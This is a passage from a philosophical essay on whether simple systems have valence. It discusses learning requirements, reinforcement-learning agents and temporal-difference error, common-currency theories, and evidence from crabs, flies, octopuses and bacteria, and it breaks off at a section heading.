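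Some people would also fail this requirement. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire tested patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. A tone warned of a puff of air to the eye. The patients learned to blink in time as well as people without amnesia if the tone was still sounding when the puff arrived, but they didn't learn if the tone had stopped half a second or more earlier. Nobody would infer from this that they no longer found a puff of air, or a broken leg, unpleasant.

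### Animals that learn little

Severed spinal cords would therefore meet a weak learning requirement, and perhaps single cells would too. So would some household thermostats, because they record when people turn the dial up and begin heating earlier the next day. But a stricter requirement may exclude creatures that suffer.

Even a moderate learning requirement has the second problem. In 1976, Seymour Benzer's laboratory described *dunce* mutant fruit flies, which could smell normally and avoided electric shock but were very poor at learning to avoid a smell paired with a shock. The flies still fled from the shock, so it would be strange if a fault in one gene had removed whatever was bad about it. It is more natural to say that the shock was as bad for them as for normal flies, if it was bad at all, and that they failed to connect it with the smell.

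Carruthers's own account supports the same conclusion. An error signal can raise or lower a stored value only if some outcomes already count as good or bad, so primary reinforcers and punishers must have value before learning begins. An animal's first burn can hurt before the animal has learned anything from it. Some preferences may never depend much on learning. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* reports that octopuses prefer crabs to other prey, even though crabs take more energy to eat and provide less energy, and that early experience doesn't change this.

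Some researchers nevertheless treat slow learning as evidence against pain. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, pain should draw an animal's attention to its cause and so lead to rapid avoidance, and learning that takes many trials would be good reason to suspect that pain is not involved. Barry Magee and Robert Elwood tested this in 2013 with shore crabs, which dislike bright light and could hide in either of two dark shelters. For each crab, one shelter always delivered a shock. Crabs that received a shock on their second trial were more likely to switch shelters on the third.

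That is fast, but a severed spinal cord also learns within half an hour, so speed alone cannot distinguish pain. Many of the crabs also left the shelter for the bright light they normally avoid, which is more telling because it is not just a stronger version of one reflex.

Defenders of the learning requirement can respond by turning it into a rule of evidence. Finding learning in an animal would then support the claim that it has valence, but failing to find learning would not count against that claim. Ginsburg and Jablonka similarly treat unlimited associative learning as a positive marker of consciousness, whose absence does not show that an animal lacks consciousness.

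"Nothing" is too strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher thinks a species is equally likely to have valence or lack it. A thorough set of tests would detect learning in 90% of species with valence and 30% of those without. If the tests find learning, the probability of valence rises from 50% to 75%. If they don't, it falls to about 13%. Now suppose the tests are crude and would detect learning in only 30% of species with valence and 10% of those without. A positive result still raises the probability to 75%, but a negative one lowers it only to about 44%.

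So the defenders are nearly right about animals that researchers have tested badly or hardly at all, such as jellyfish before 2023. They are wrong about well-studied cases, unless they think learning is no more common in systems with valence than in systems without it. If that were so, finding learning would not be evidence of valence either.

The change also weakens their answer to the liberality objection. We can tell from an ordinary thermostat's parts that it can't learn. But if the absence of learning never counts against valence, it doesn't count against the thermostat having valence. A defender who wants to exclude the thermostat but not the *dunce* fly has to point to some other difference, such as what happens inside the fly between the shock and the escape.

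## Simple reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents are programs that learn from rewards and penalties. We can write down everything that happens inside the simplest ones, whereas nobody can yet trace everything that happens inside a fly between a shock and its escape. These simple agents meet a moderate learning requirement by design, yet hardly anyone thinks they feel anything.

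### An agent with two stored numbers

At each step, the agent registers which state it is in (its situation, as far as it can tell situations apart) and takes an action. It then receives a reward signal, a number representing how good or bad the outcome was. It also stores a value, Q, for each action in each state.

Suppose there is only one state and two actions. Stepping on a hot tile brings a reward of −1, and stepping on a plain tile brings 0. After each step, the agent updates the value of the action it took:

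Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward, α is the learning rate, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old value. This is the rule that Carruthers gives for apples, with the reward in place of the experienced value. If α is 0.5 and both values start at 0, the value of the hot tile changes as follows:

- first touch: 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5
- second touch: −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.75

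An agent that always takes the action with the higher value would never touch the hot tile a second time, because after one trial the hot tile has a value of −0.5 and the plain tile has a value of 0. Designers therefore often make agents act at random some of the time, so that the agents keep trying actions that once went badly.

This agent learns faster than a rat's severed spinal cord and, unlike the cord, it stores a value. It would still fail the test in which a rat presses a lever less after the pellets have made it ill in a different place, because the agent changes an action's value only when it takes that action. If someone cooled the tile, an agent that had stopped stepping on it would keep avoiding it. The penalty also changes only one number and leaves the agent no warier of anything else.

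### Predicting the penalty

In most tasks the penalty comes some time after the action that led to it. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, lets an agent learn from its own predictions before the final outcome is known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to driving. A driver who expects a 30-minute trip but after 10 minutes thinks 35 more remain can raise the estimate to 45 before arriving.

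The agent stores a value V for each state, which estimates the total reward to come. When it moves from state s to state s′, it calculates the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent then adds αδ to V(s). A positive error δ means things turned out better than predicted, and a negative one means they turned out worse.

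In a simple example, an agent walks from a doorway to a mat and then to the hot tile, where each walk ends. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. On the first walk, δ is 0 at the mat and −1 at the tile, so the mat's value falls to −0.5. On the second walk, stepping from the doorway onto the mat gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.45. The error is now negative before the agent reaches the tile, and the error at the tile has shrunk from −1 to −0.5.

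Tomasik (2014) explains in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that brief bursts of dopamine in animals' midbrains closely match δ. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts a reward, the burst comes at the cue instead of the reward. If the expected reward doesn't arrive, the dopamine neurons fire less than usual. The match is worse for bad outcomes, because the neurons' firing rate has little room to drop before it reaches zero. Tomasik describes a 2002 model in which another chemical, serotonin, carries most of the negative signal.

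*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) concludes from such similarities that emotions are manifestations of temporal-difference processing. On this view, both emotions and δ arise from assessing how a situation has changed, and both affect what the agent does next. But *E. coli* also acts on the difference between its present and recent surroundings, so these similarities alone would only narrowly exclude bacteria from having emotions.

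Dopamine is also a poor guide to pleasure. Tomasik points out that people get most of their pleasure from consuming a reward, but once they have learned that a cue predicts the reward, the dopamine burst comes at the cue. He therefore suggests that liking corresponds to r and learning to δ. If he is right, the close match between δ and dopamine is evidence that such agents resemble animals in how they learn, but much weaker evidence that they resemble animals in valence.

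### Tomasik's argument

Tomasik nevertheless thinks that the resemblance matters morally. His argument has three premises:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many operations relevant to wellbeing a mind carries out and how complex they are.
2. Present reinforcement-learning programs carry out simplified versions of important operations in animal minds.
3. These operations are relevant to an agent's wellbeing.
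4. So present reinforcement-learning agents deserve a very small but non-zero degree of moral consideration.

In support of the first premise, Tomasik argues that "conscious" is a word like "table", which we apply to a cluster of physical things with no sharp boundary. He adds that if sentience had appeared at a single point in evolution, two wholly unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child. But a property can come in degrees and still be completely absent from most things. Flight also evolved gradually, and earthworms cannot fly at all. Tomasik might answer that we decide how broadly to apply the word "conscious". He quotes the philosopher Steve Torrance, who objects that my own consciousness is a fact I know about, and that anyone who denied it would be mistaken, not just making a different choice.

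The second premise is the best supported, at least for temporal-difference learning. It has less support for other methods, such as those that breed populations of networks and keep the most successful, because it is unclear whether a single brain does anything similar.

The third premise needs a reason why this resemblance matters when others don't. Computers and people can both add and store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but nobody concludes from this that computers have interests. Tomasik answers that reinforcement learning gives an agent goals and that the reward defines how far it has satisfied them. This comes close to assuming that the agent has functional valence, which is the point in dispute. He also guesses that we would care less about a process of liking if it occurred apart from the rest of a mind, as it would in the agent with two stored numbers.

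Tomasik gives such agents little weight because they lack nearly everything else that animal minds have. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, around 200 of which contain dopamine, and behaves flexibly enough to survive and reproduce. Tomasik supposes that, per learning update, a fly matters thousands of times more than a program, though he says he made that number up. But a computer can make thousands of updates in the time a fly makes one, so the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect.

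For readers who think that a being is either sentient or not, Tomasik replaces degrees of sentience with probability. Any chance that a program suffers gives it some moral weight in expectation. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't distinguish the program from a thermostat, which someone sufficiently uncertain about sentience would also give some chance of suffering. As a response to the liberality objection, Tomasik's view makes valence in simple systems easier to accept by making the amounts tiny, although it is still surprising that a thermostat could be even slightly unhappy.

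### Valence as the output of an objective function

A more direct definition of valence would settle the question. In *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry*, Ruffini, Castaldo and colleagues (2024) define an agent as a system that models the world, plans, and acts to maximise an objective function. This function scores how things are going, and that score is the agent's valence. They developed the framework to model depression, which they treat as a persistently low score, perhaps caused by a wrong model of the world or a faulty objective function.

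They count animals, plants and "life in general" as agents, and they also apply the definition to artificial systems. A chess program easily meets it because the program has a model of the game, plans several moves ahead, and picks moves to maximise a score. That score might be −2.5 when the program is behind by the equivalent of two and a half pawns. Under the definition, the program therefore has low valence in a bad position and presumably higher valence after its opponent blunders.

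The hot-tile agent is a less clear case, because it neither plans nor keeps a separate model of its surroundings. But Ruffini and colleagues allow an agent's model to be built into its design rather than stored explicitly. If we are equally lenient about planning, a thermostat could qualify. We could score the room by its distance from 20 °C, so that 17 °C gives −3 and 20 °C gives 0. We could then describe the thermostat as acting to raise the score.

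This liberality does little harm in psychiatry, where the patients are people and nobody doubts that they have valence. It is a problem if we want the definition to tell us which systems have valence. Ruffini and colleagues also write that whether valence is positive or negative "is not a crucial distinction", since any scale of numbers will do. But the distinction is crucial for ordinary valence, because someone with a broken leg is in pain and does not merely have less pleasure than usual.

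### Adding a constant to every reward

The numbers alone do not establish that distinction. Adding 10 to both rewards in the hot-tile task gives 9 for the hot tile and 10 for the plain tile. The plain tile is still better by 1, so the best policy (rule for choosing actions) is the same, but the agent no longer receives any penalties. Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who notes that a robot altered in this way would still yell for help when injured, so the pain would apparently not have gone away.

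But adding a constant to the rewards can change the behaviour of an agent that is still learning. Suppose we add 10, both stored values start at 0, and the agent touches the hot tile first. That tile's value rises to 4.5, so an agent that always takes the higher value keeps returning to it and never learns that the plain one is better. If we subtract 10 instead, each action lowers the stored value of the tile touched, so the agent switches between the tiles. It touches the hot one four times in its first nine steps before settling on the plain one. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that a constant of this kind works like a change in the starting values. When 10 is added to the rewards, starting both values at 10 would restore the original behaviour exactly.

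A defender could therefore identify valence with δ, which measures rewards against the agent's expectations. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose this as a definition of happiness, leaving aside whether anyone feels it. Adding 10 to every reward, with γ at 0.9 and no end to the task, eventually raises every stored value by 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. The new error is then:

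(r + 10) + 0.9 × (V(s′) + 100) − (V(s) + 100) = r + 0.9V(s′) − V(s)

Once the values have adjusted, the added terms cancel, so δ has the same size and sign as before. Until then, the agent would be happier than usual about everything, including the hot tile.

The definition also fits some ordinary judgements. Daswani and Leike describe an airline passenger who gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but the passenger's prospects are much worse, so δ is negative. They also tested the definition on happiness ratings from more than 17,000 people who played a gambling game on their phones. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model based only on accumulated reward. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because players could expect to win little on average, which makes the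 two models hard to tell apart.

But δ is zero when an agent predicts its rewards correctly. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at every step forever and has learned to expect it. The value of its state is −10, so δ = −1 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 0. Yet a person with a constant, fully expected toothache is still in pain. Daswani and Leike can accept this, because they distinguish happiness from pleasure and identify pleasure with the reward. The candidate for the valence of pain is then once again the reward, whose zero point is arbitrary.

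Another reply sets the zero point by whether the agent would prefer nothing at all. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy when episodes can end. If leaving brings 0, the agent does best to leave immediately when every step brings −1, but to stay when every step brings 9. Tomasik doubts that this explains the difference between pleasure and pain, since he would still feel both if he knew exactly when he was going to die. He prefers to define a negative state as one the agent tries to get out of, but admits that it is often unclear whether an agent is doing this. For example, a program that balances a pole might be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

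The point about adding a constant therefore refutes the idea that a negative reward is a negative state, but it doesn't rule out negative states in artificial agents. Tomasik cites evidence that people have partly separate systems for seeking good things and avoiding bad ones. A designer could copy this by using two signals that affect behaviour in different ways. Adding a constant to one signal would then not turn it into the other.

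### Rewards that never enter the agent

The agents discussed so far receive their reward and use it in a calculation. In many larger systems, a separate training program scores what the agent did and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Williams points out that when a language model was trained on a maze, the reward was external to the model and changed the weights directly, so nothing in the model had to represent it. Reward then works rather like natural selection, which gave *E. coli* its attraction to serine without any cell having to register that other cells had starved.

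Even if the training program counts as part of the agent during training, engineers can later run the network without that program, which leaves it with no reward signal. One reason to count the program as part of the agent is that, as Tomasik notes, it isn't always clear which lines of code belong to the agent and which to its environment. Another is that the brain's dopamine system also adjusts connections elsewhere in the brain. Unlike the training program, though, the dopamine system stays with the animal for life.

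A more promising reply is that the objection applies only to some agents. A temporal-difference learner calculates δ from its own stored predictions, so it has an internal state with a sign and a degree whenever things go better or worse than predicted. An agent whose trainer adjusts its policy directly may have no such state, even if it behaves in the same way. The weak form of the approach–avoidance criterion would not distinguish between these two agents.

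### Switching the learning off

A temporal-difference learner stops learning if we set its learning rate, α, to 0. If we do this after the hot-tile agent's first touch, the agent keeps choosing the plain tile, and we could then remove the reward signal without changing its behaviour. Tomasik observes that an agent might in this way learn to do exactly what a thermostat does, and would then differ from the thermostat only in having been trained.

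He replies with the case of an elderly woman whose brain can no longer update the values of her actions. For a while she would seem fairly normal, and could be our friend and tell us about her experiences. We would still care about her, so a being can matter without being able to learn from reward. Something like this happens in Parkinson's disease, in which people lose dopamine and do worse on some tests of this kind of learning. The *dunce* flies, which fled from shocks but could barely learn from them, also support this conclusion.

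The woman differs importantly from the frozen agent, as Tomasik recognises, because she presumably still has the systems that turn signals from her body into "this feels bad". Touching a hot pan would hurt her even if she learned nothing from it, whereas nothing inside the frozen agent would register the heat of the hot tile as bad.

The agent still looks up a stored value each time it chooses. A stored value is not itself valence, because valence occurs at a particular time. But Williams allows that a state guiding a decision might be valence, as when someone feels better thinking about one restaurant than another. So the frozen agent might keep a very simple counterpart of dread at the prospect of the tile but have no counterpart of pain when it is on the tile. This would be a strange kind of valence, but it isn't obviously impossible.

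Tomasik would extend some concern to goal-directed programs that have never learned anything. He recognises that this could include route planners, translation programs and perhaps even proteins, which fold to minimise their energy, but replies that such things may have exceedingly little weight. A thermostat is not a counterexample to a view this inclusive, but a biologist who adopted the view would need a separate way to measure how much valence a shrimp has.

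### What larger agents add

Giving the hot-tile agent a billion tiles would only lengthen its table of values. By contrast, a larger agent with a neural network can estimate the value of states it has never visited, and one that learns what leads to what can revise its plans when an outcome changes, as the rat with the lever does. Engineers had built agents of both kinds well before 2025.

Networks trained with external rewards can contain their own estimates of how well they are doing. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer of a language model were enough to predict, before the model began its answer, whether the answer would be right. Other units tracked something like δ, peaking when the model found a crucial step and dipping when it made a mistake. The researchers call the first group "value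 neurons" and the second "dopamine neurons", by analogy with the brain.

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. Averaged over the four layers they tested, this reduced the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%. Setting the same number of random units to zero left it at 74.6%. Factual recall, which they tested in only one of these layers, changed little. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the units they chose may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons.

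If the finding holds up, it weakens the objections from external rewards and from frozen policies. Even if only the training program had access to the reward, and that program is no longer running, the trained network may still contain a graded signal that rises and falls with its prospects. But the signal tracks the chance of a correct answer, and Williams points out that a cool-headed chess player can follow how a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. The evidence for functional valence would be better if changing the signal also made the model prolong or end what it was doing, whatever its chances of being right.

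## Requiring a central evaluation

One restriction is to count approach and avoidance only when they pass through a central evaluation, an internal state that many kinds of input feed and many processes use. A fly may have such a state between a shock and its escape, one that registers the shock as bad and that the rest of the brain can use. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the signal goes to the leg through the spinal cord, and the kick needs no such state. Someone who realises that the house is on fire becomes alarmed whether they smelled smoke or heard a shout, and the alarm changes where they look, what they do and what they remember.

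The restriction therefore combines two requirements. Convergence means that many inputs affect one state, and wide use means that many processes draw on that state. A system can meet one requirement without the other.

### Three roles for valence, and a separate route to action

Carruthers gives valence three main roles:

- Decision: people imagine their options, respond to each with some pleasure or displeasure, and generally choose the one that ranks highest overall.
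- Evaluative learning: outcomes that are better or worse than expected change stored values.
- Bias: valence steers perception toward good or bad things and influences what gets attention.

He does not limit the first role to people, since some birds can plan several steps ahead even when they cannot see the things the plan involves.

On Carruthers's account, valence affects action indirectly, by influencing decisions, and does not itself start movements. In his example of the bear, the appraisal of danger directly causes the urge to run, without going through the negative valence of fear. He thinks animals sometimes pursue what they do not enjoy because an appraisal can drive the pursuit directly.

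*E. coli* seems to have only the direct route, so on this account its movements need not involve valence. But the split between appraisal and valence is also a problem for the restriction. Someone who runs from a bear is terrified, but the terror may not cause the running. Carruthers adds that valence strengthens some urges over time until they become habits, which might then need little evaluation. The restriction should therefore apply to the whole animal, not each movement. An animal would qualify if it had a central evaluation that could guide approach and avoidance, even if many of its movements bypassed that evaluation.

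### Whether valence is closer to behaviour

Martínez and Barlassina, in *The informational profile of valence*, place valence closer to action than Carruthers does. They hold that an unpleasant state is a command to get less of something, not, as Carruthers holds, a representation of something as bad. They use two rules of thumb to tell commands from descriptions. A state is probably a command if it carries more information about what the animal will do than about the world, and if it arises nearer to movement than to the senses. Seeing a tree is a description on both counts. If we know that someone sees a tree, we know a lot about what is in front of them and little about what they will do next.

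Their main example is a 1976 study of how pleasant people find warm and cold stimuli. The answer depends on body temperature, and a simplified version has four equally likely cases:

| Body | Stimulus | Feeling | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| too cold | warm | pleasant | keep it |
| too cold | cold | unpleasant | get away |
| too hot | warm | unpleasant | get away |
| too hot | cold | pleasant | keep it |

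If we know only that the stimulus feels pleasant, it is still equally likely to be warm or cold. The feeling carries no information about the stimulus alone or the body alone. But we can predict from it what the person will tend to do, which gives us one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

However, the feeling also carries one bit of information about the body and the stimulus together, namely whether one offsets the other. Martínez and Barlassina anticipate this reply and object that "cold body and warm stimulus, or hot body and cold stimulus" is a disjunctive (either-or) property, a kind that minds do not usually represent.

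This objection is weaker than it looks, because the physiologist Michel Cabanac gives a description with no "or" in it in *Pleasure the common currency* (1992). According to Cabanac, a stimulus is pleasant while it helps the body return to its normal temperature and becomes nearly indifferent once the body gets there. Helping to restore a normal temperature is a single property that matters to survival. The example therefore leaves open whether the feeling is a command, an evaluation or both.

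The two sides agree on a good deal, and this agreement matters more for the liberality objection. Martínez and Barlassina do not identify valence with instructions to the muscles. A marathon runner may find the last miles horrible but keep running because the command "less of this" competes with other motives. They also hold that valence arises only after the brain has combined information about the world with information about the body. Either theory could therefore support a requirement that such information converge.

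But their two rules would not exclude bacteria. Knowing how much phosphate-carrying CheY an *E. coli* cell contains helps us predict how soon the cell will tumble, but reveals little about which chemical has changed. The signal also acts at the last step before the motors, so it resembles a command more than a description by both rules. Martínez and Barlassina can accept this, because their rules sort signals by content and do not imply that every command is a valenced state.

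### A common currency

An animal that is cold, tired and hungry cannot satisfy every need at once, and the needs have no obvious common unit. According to the common-currency hypothesis, animals compare their options on one internal scale. Cabanac proposed that this scale is pleasure, and that people act to maximize their net pleasure.

He and a colleague tested this on volunteers who walked on a treadmill in swimsuits and tennis shoes. The room temperature ranged from 5 to 25 °C and the slope from 0 to 24%. In some sessions the volunteers rated the temperature and the exercise separately, and the researchers added the two ratings. In others, the researchers fixed either the temperature or the slope and let the volunteers adjust the other. The volunteers chose a cold room when the slope was steep, and a steep slope when the room was cold. After an hour they had generally settled on combinations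 where the summed ratings were high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cold air rates −4 and level walking 0, for a total of −4. Climbing warms the walker, so the temperature now rates −1, but the effort rates −2. The total rises to −3, so the hypothesis predicts that the walker will climb.

The experiment shows that ratings of pleasure can predict choices. It does not show that pleasure produced those choices, since the volunteers' preferences might have caused both the ratings and the choices. In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026), the philosopher Chandra Sripada distinguishes the utility scale used in economics, which summarizes choices, from a mechanistic common currency, which is a quantity inside the system that causes them. If someone chooses consistently enough, an economist can construct a utility scale by giving each option a number such that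 the person always picks the option with the highest number, whether or not anything in the person's head corresponds to the numbers.

Proposals about common currencies often leave unclear whether the currency is a quantity inside the animal or something the animal's choices serve. The philosopher David Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, notes that the candidates range from pleasure and pain to biological fitness. Fitness could hardly be the internal quantity, because no animal can tell how many descendants it will have. It could still be what natural selection has shaped the animal's choices to promote.

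A scale can help with the liberality objection only if it produces the system's choices. If it only had to describe them, any thermostat would have one, since a thermostat acts as if it preferred temperatures near its setting.

Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the internal quantity and seeing whether the choices change too. Williams describes two recent studies of language models that differ in this respect. Ren and colleagues asked models which of two conversations had made them happier, and found the answers consistent enough to fit a scale. Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracked which tasks a model preferred. When they strengthened the pattern, the model could choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. This is better evidence of a mechanism than consistent answers are, but removing the pattern left the model's ordinary choices almost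 unchanged, and strengthening it had no effect in a larger model.

Researchers disagree about whether human brains contain a common currency. Many neurons become more active as an option becomes more valuable to the person choosing, and researchers have often concluded that these neurons encode value. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv consider the possibility that the brain contains no such quantity. The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that people have no universal scale of value and compare options only relative to a particular goal, motive or current state.

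Others accept that people rank their options but doubt that valence determines the ranking. Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, points out that people also decide by their plans, commitments and beliefs about what is right. He thinks that if deliberation has a common currency, it is utility, and that "utility" is just a name for how someone's preferences rank the options, whatever those preferences are based on.

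Sripada defends the hypothesis by narrowing it. Among other refinements, he distinguishes a value signal that guides a choice from one that registers an outcome and updates what the system has learned. A brain might have one without the other, and a single pathway that bypasses value would not refute the hypothesis for either signal.

This dispute limits how strict the restriction can be. If the restriction required a single scale for everything, and Hayden and Niv were right, it would exclude human beings, whose valence is beyond doubt. Carruthers's version is less vulnerable to this problem. He reports that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, so he prefers to speak of a common scale, on which people can compare the two, instead of a common currency. Central evaluation could then consist of two or more states, as long as each had many inputs and many uses.

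### Convergence in a bacterium

*E. coli* meets the requirement for convergence well. It has five types of receptor, which between them respond to amino acids, sugars, short chains of amino acids, acidity, temperature and the cell's own energy supply. All five act on the enzyme CheA. Suppose rising serine lowers CheA's activity by 3 units while a repellent raises it by 2. The net change is −1, so the current run will tend to last longer. Cabanac proposed the same kind of sum for people on a treadmill.

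CheA's activity is also a cause of the cell's behaviour, not just a summary of it. Mutants without CheA hardly ever tumble and cannot follow a gradient. In this narrow respect, the evidence for a common currency is better in *E. coli* than in people.

A reinforcement-learning agent meets this requirement by design. Its programmer may give it points for finding food and deduct points for collisions and wasted fuel, but the agent receives one total. An ordinary thermostat fails because it has only one input, but a heating controller that combined temperature, humidity and the price of electricity into one score would pass. Requiring only that inputs converge on a single evaluation therefore does little to answer the liberality objection.

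### Wide use does most of the excluding

In *E. coli*, CheA's activity mainly affects the motors and the resetting of the receptors. The resetting somewhat resembles Carruthers's third role, because it changes how the cell senses its surroundings. But it follows good and bad changes alike, and does not direct the cell's sensing toward whatever matters most. It also leaves no lasting record of what was good or bad. CheA's activity is a shared signal for steering, but it has little influence on anything else. The cell controls when to divide and which sugars to digest mainly through other pathways.

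Requiring wide use also excludes the Braitenberg vehicle with an alarm variable, if we count roles rather than individual effects. The variable speeds up the wheels and sharpens the steering, but both effects are changes in movement. It doesn't affect learning or what the sensors pick up.

Learning programs are harder to exclude. The hot-tile agent uses its reward to update stored values and uses those values to choose, so it already fills the first two roles in a simple way. Some agents also store past experiences and replay some of them during training, most often those that produced the largest temporal-difference errors. The error therefore partly determines what the program processes next, as attention does. A small program could thus fill all three roles crudely, though the roles would be divided among several related numbers.

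A defender might answer that replaying stored data is not attention, or that looking up a value is not imagining an option. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the roles harder to fill, so some animals might fail too. Many animals that presumably feel pain have shown no sign of imagining the future. It would be safer to require some version of each of the three roles, without specifying how sophisticated it must be, and to accept that some small programs will pass.

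### Octopus arms, jellyfish and sea stars

The word "central" suggests a brain, but most of an octopus's roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. A severed arm still pulls away from a harmful stimulus. That withdrawal should not count as valenced by itself, and neither should a reflex in a severed spinal cord. The test should be whether an injury to the arm affects an evaluation that the whole animal uses.

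An experiment that the neurobiologist Robyn Crook published in 2021 suggests that octopuses evaluate injury centrally. She injected dilute acid into one arm of each octopus and kept it in a chamber that it had previously preferred. Afterwards the octopuses avoided that chamber, whereas octopuses injected with harmless salt water did not. When she numbed the injured arm with a local anaesthetic, the octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had received relief. The anaesthetic had no such effect on octopuses that hadn't been given acid. An arm cannot choose a chamber on its own, so the injury must have affected some state that guides the whole animal. That state played a part in both learning and choice, which is good evidence that the animal uses it widely.

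Box jellyfish are a less clear case. They have four eye-bearing structures, connected by a ring of nerves. Each structure helps set the rhythm of swimming, and one can learn even after researchers detach it. A jellyfish may therefore have several local evaluations instead of one that the whole animal shares.

A sea star has a ring of nerve around its mouth and a nerve cord along each arm, but no brain. As it crawls, one arm usually leads and the others follow. If the ring is damaged, the arms may pull in different directions. Perhaps no single state settles which way is best, and the direction results from competition among the arms.

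If the outcome of such a competition counted as a central evaluation, a Braitenberg vehicle would seem to have one too, since its direction also results from two competing signals, which meet only in the movement of the cart. A defender of the requirement could ask whether the parts influence one another before the body moves. The sea star's arms can do this through the nerve ring, whereas the vehicle's two wires never interact. This test would exclude the vehicle without requiring a brain, but it would not by itself show that the arms exchange anything about good and bad.

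Nobody knows whether sea stars or jellyfish have valence, so excluding them would not be an obvious mistake. The case for valence in octopuses is stronger, and they meet the requirement of a central evaluation.

### Insects and the midbrain

Andrew Barron, who studies insect brains, and the philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects have a centre of the right sort. Their paper, *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, starts from the neuroscientist Björn Merker's view that the human midbrain can support basic experience without the cortex. They argue that the vertebrate midbrain combines information about the surroundings and the body's position and needs, which lets the animal act as a unit. They think a group of structures in the insect brain does the same job. They contrast insects with the worm *C. elegans*, which moves around more when hungry but does not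 seem to search for food where it found some before.

Their conclusion concerns experience, which the restriction does not require. The restriction requires an evaluation, and a combined model of the surroundings does not by itself provide one. A car's navigation system can represent the car's location and the route home without registering either as good. Research on fruit flies provides some evidence of evaluation. In a part of the fly's brain called the mushroom body, some dopamine neurons signal rewards and others signal punishments, and both kinds change how the fly later responds to smells. Like Carruthers's account of human brains, this suggests at least two evaluative signals rather than one.

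The philosopher Christopher Hill replied to Klein and Barron in *Insects: Still looking like zombies* (2016). He argues that the behaviour the midbrain can support is much more primitive than the behaviour that seems to depend on consciousness in people. He also finds only a weak similarity between what insects do and what people do consciously. These are serious objections to the claim that insects have experiences, but they do little to weaken the evidence for a shared evaluation. Someone who attributes only functional valence to insects can therefore accept both objections.

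Hill's reply also points to a gap that would remain even if the evaluation were beyond dispute. According to Mikhalevich, the philosopher Walter Veit holds that valence evolved as a common currency that reflects the fitness value of different actions. She observes that even if valence evolved because it was useful, consciousness might be only a by-product, unless the two are parts of the same trait. A central evaluation might therefore perform its whole function without being felt.

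### Value without pleasure or pain

Central evaluation may not even be enough for functional valence. Williams points out that human brains probably contain several kinds of value signal, some of which seem unrelated to pleasure or pain. Researchers use graded values to explain how people allocate attention and form habits. A bored volunteer in an economics experiment can track the changing value of each option while feeling much the same throughout. Williams therefore treats a common currency as a weak marker of valence.

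A defender of the restriction can reply that each of these signals has a narrow job. If one guides attention and another trains habits, neither is widely used, and the restriction correctly leaves both out. This reply would fail if neuroscientists found a single signal that guided choice, learning and attention in people but could change without making them feel better or worse. Carruthers could call that signal unconscious valence, since he allows that valence need not be felt. But he would then have to explain what makes it valence rather than just another measure of value, and he could not do that by citing its three roles alone.

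## Requiring trade-offs

An animal that compares good and bad things on an internal scale should be able to settle conflicts between them. If food lies beyond something harmful, the animal should accept more harm for better food, and less harm when it has just eaten. In a motivational trade-off like this, how much harm an animal accepts, or how much benefit it gives up, depends on what it gains in exchange. One could therefore strengthen the approach–avoidance criterion by also requiring that a valenced system be able to make such trade-offs.

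### Why paying a price suggests more than a reflex

*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* gives the usual reasoning. A reflex should be the same whatever else an animal needs, whereas a decision takes its other needs into account. Suppose a crab leaves a poor shell after a weak shock but stays in a good one until the shock is stronger. The strength of the shock alone doesn't explain when the crab leaves, so something inside the crab must combine it with the quality of the shell.

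A trade-off requirement is stricter than requiring a response that varies with the system's internal state. A thermostat with a night setting has such a response, but it never trades one thing off against another.

Brown and Birch (2025) point out in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* that not everything biologists call a trade-off is relevant. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids, and a wasp that stays too long in one patch of hosts may miss a better one. Some species seem to follow a fixed rule, under which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts the wasp has met in the patch. Natural selection shaped the rule to fit the costs and benefits, so the wasp doesn't have to weigh them itself. A trade-off is motivational only if the animal itself represents the options and balances them as it acts.

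The restriction is therefore harder to apply than it looks, because an experimenter can observe that an animal gives up more for a better reward, but not whether it weighed the reward against what it gave up.

### Crabs, bees and iguanas

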